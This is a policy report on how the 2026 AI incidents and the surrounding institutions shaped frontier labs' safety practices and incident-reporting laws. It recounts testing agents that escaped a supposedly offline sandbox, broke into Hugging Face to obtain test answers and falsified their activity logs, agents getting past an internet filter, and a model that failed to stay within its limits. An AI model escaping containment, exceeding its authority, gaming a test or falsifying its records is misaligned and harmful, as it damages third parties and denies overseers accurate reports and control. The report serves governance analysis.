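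Anthropic belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and worked closely with the British and American institutes, but none of these bodies could hold it to its earlier policy. Anthropic and OpenAI later said they would support the option of a pause, on condition that well-resourced labs in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The institute noted that neither company had said what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

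### Who discovered the Hugging Face break-in?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI had apparently not told them to do either. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

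Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, before anybody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later, and has since acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. No government institute or industry body is known to have helped discover the attack.

Outside testing before a release could hardly have prevented the damage. Institutes test models to protect the people who will use them, but these agents did their damage inside a lab's own testing programme, before OpenAI had released one of the models. The institute's finding that OpenAI's outside testers finish late suggests that this gap in outside testing was not unusual.

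OpenAI then invited in METR and Redwood Research. Their report revealed things that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, including that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the problem.

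Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of the lab's behavior. A full inquiry would have examined who saw the warnings in May, whom they told and why the tests continued.

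### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the break-in, OpenAI accepted a costly delay of a kind that its safety framework had never publicly caused. It announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

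The accidents are by far the most likely cause of these pauses. They happened first, the companies linked their new precautions to them, and the precautions addressed the same kind of failure. Neither company appears to have credited a government institute or the Frontier Model Forum. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run, so their report did not prolong the pause. OpenAI may have learned from their work earlier, however.

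A second pause followed in September. By OpenAI's account, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. AP instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In both versions an accident prompted the decision, but the difference matters for who deserves credit, because a lab that stops after catching its own agent is more careful than one that stops because the government is angry.

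Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its internal tests had reportedly found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. This is the clearest recent example of a lab giving up a release over a safety problem, and the lab seems to have found the problem itself.

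AISI may have indirectly influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions, which contradicted OpenAI's own tests and might have led OpenAI to test the successor more strictly. But AISI published that finding on 28 September, when the press was already reporting the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI influenced it without knowing when OpenAI first saw the results and whether it changed its tests afterwards.

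### Why no American law required a report

OpenAI may have had no duty under American law to report the Hugging Face attack. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but an official from the governor's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as injury, death or damage above $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. According to Arnold and Llerena, it applies only if all of the following are true:

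- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

In July, the two lawyers wrote that the first two conditions were arguably met and that the third was the hardest to satisfy. The later discovery that agents had falsified their logs strengthens the case that the first was met, but the third remains uncertain because the attack injured nobody and cost little.

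New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law define critical incidents in the same words. Their 72-hour deadlines are much tighter than California's, but they apply only to incidents that meet the definition. Once both laws are in force, a lab could have another accident like this one and still argue that it doesn't have to report it to any of the three states.

Amendments narrowed SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they limited some types of incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed assessments of the risks from models that companies use internally, the part of the bill closest to what went wrong at OpenAI.

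Wiener believes an even earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is not neutral, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said this. But SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits, which would have given an outsider a chance to notice the warnings in May. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after OpenAI's leaders had opposed it and eight members of Congress had called the dangers hypothetical. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

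Europe's rules worked better but still had gaps. OpenAI did notify the EU about the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). However, the EU does not require an independent investigation or make labs share what they learn with one another. Kara points out that although several places already had reporting laws, the public learned of the year's incidents from the labs themselves, the companies they had breached, independent researchers and government testers.

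Labs may have shared more through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel, but the details of its use were unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a background paper for its index. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI used the channel in May, when an early warning would have been most useful.

GovAI recommends that laws cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would be investigated independently. Developers would have to keep specified data, make it easier to identify which agent did what, and show that they had fixed the failure. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for labs that report early and honestly.

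These proposals would probably have caught the warnings in May, but broader duties also give labs a reason to look less hard for problems, because they must report whatever they find. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a lab can't avoid reporting by skipping them, and letting labs combine and anonymise their reports. Periodic reports would also take less time from staff dealing with an accident, though the most severe cases would still need an immediate call to the authorities.

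### Weighing the causes

Staff pressure is the hardest cause to measure. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. Several researchers resigned in 2026 and publicly explained why. But staff and managers were reacting to the same accidents, so the accidents could have caused both the letter and the pauses. A dated account of a meeting where staff objections changed a decision would help show that staff pressure had its own effect, but none appears to be public.

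Customers seem to matter most for disclosure, judging by the high scores of companies that sell to businesses. They have less influence on testing before release because few buyers know what a good test looks like.

Accidents also led to some of the newest arrangements between the labs and outside bodies, including the assessors who started work inside OpenAI in November and the auditors promised in the White House accord. The institutes therefore help respond to accidents, even ones they did not discover. For example, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on control incidents, though the labs had begun to tighten their controls two months earlier.

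The evidence that these institutions caused changes in labs' practices is strongest where an outside body asked for something specific by a set date, or reported a flaw that the lab then fixed. It is weakest for slow changes, such as declining openness, that have several possible causes and no clear starting point. The ratings below are judgments about what caused each change, which can be uncertain even when the change itself is well documented.

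| Change | Likeliest main cause | Other plausible causes | Evidence for the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that companies took on their 2023 White House promises | Unclear | Commercial interest, the Forum's guidance, the promises themselves | Weak, because nobody scored the companies beforehand |
| Repairs to safeguards after government tests, 2025 | Findings by AISI and CAISI | The labs' own tests | Fairly strong, though it comes mostly from the companies |
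| More companies with safety frameworks, 2024–25 | The Seoul promise to governments | Rivals' example, expected EU rules | Strong on timing |
| Fuller frameworks, 2025–26 | EU and Californian law | The Seoul promise, the Forum's guidance | Moderate |
| New disclosures to the transparency index, 2024 | The university team's requests | Customers, publicity | Strong, but the effect faded |
| Lower transparency scores, 2025 | Harder questions, and probably commercial secrecy | New companies in the index, less cooperation with it | Weak |
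| Weaker pledges to pause, 2025–26 | Competition | Legal risk under SB 53 | Moderate |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face's own disclosure | Reporting duties in Europe, a wish to be open | Moderate |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | Accidents with their own agents | Staff and political pressure | Strong |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | Further accidents | Anger in Washington | Moderate, because accounts differ |
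| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal tests | The summer's accidents, AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra | Moderate, because it rests on press reports |
| Outside assessors inside OpenAI, November 2026 | Political pressure after the accidents | Anthropic's example, staff pressure | Moderate |
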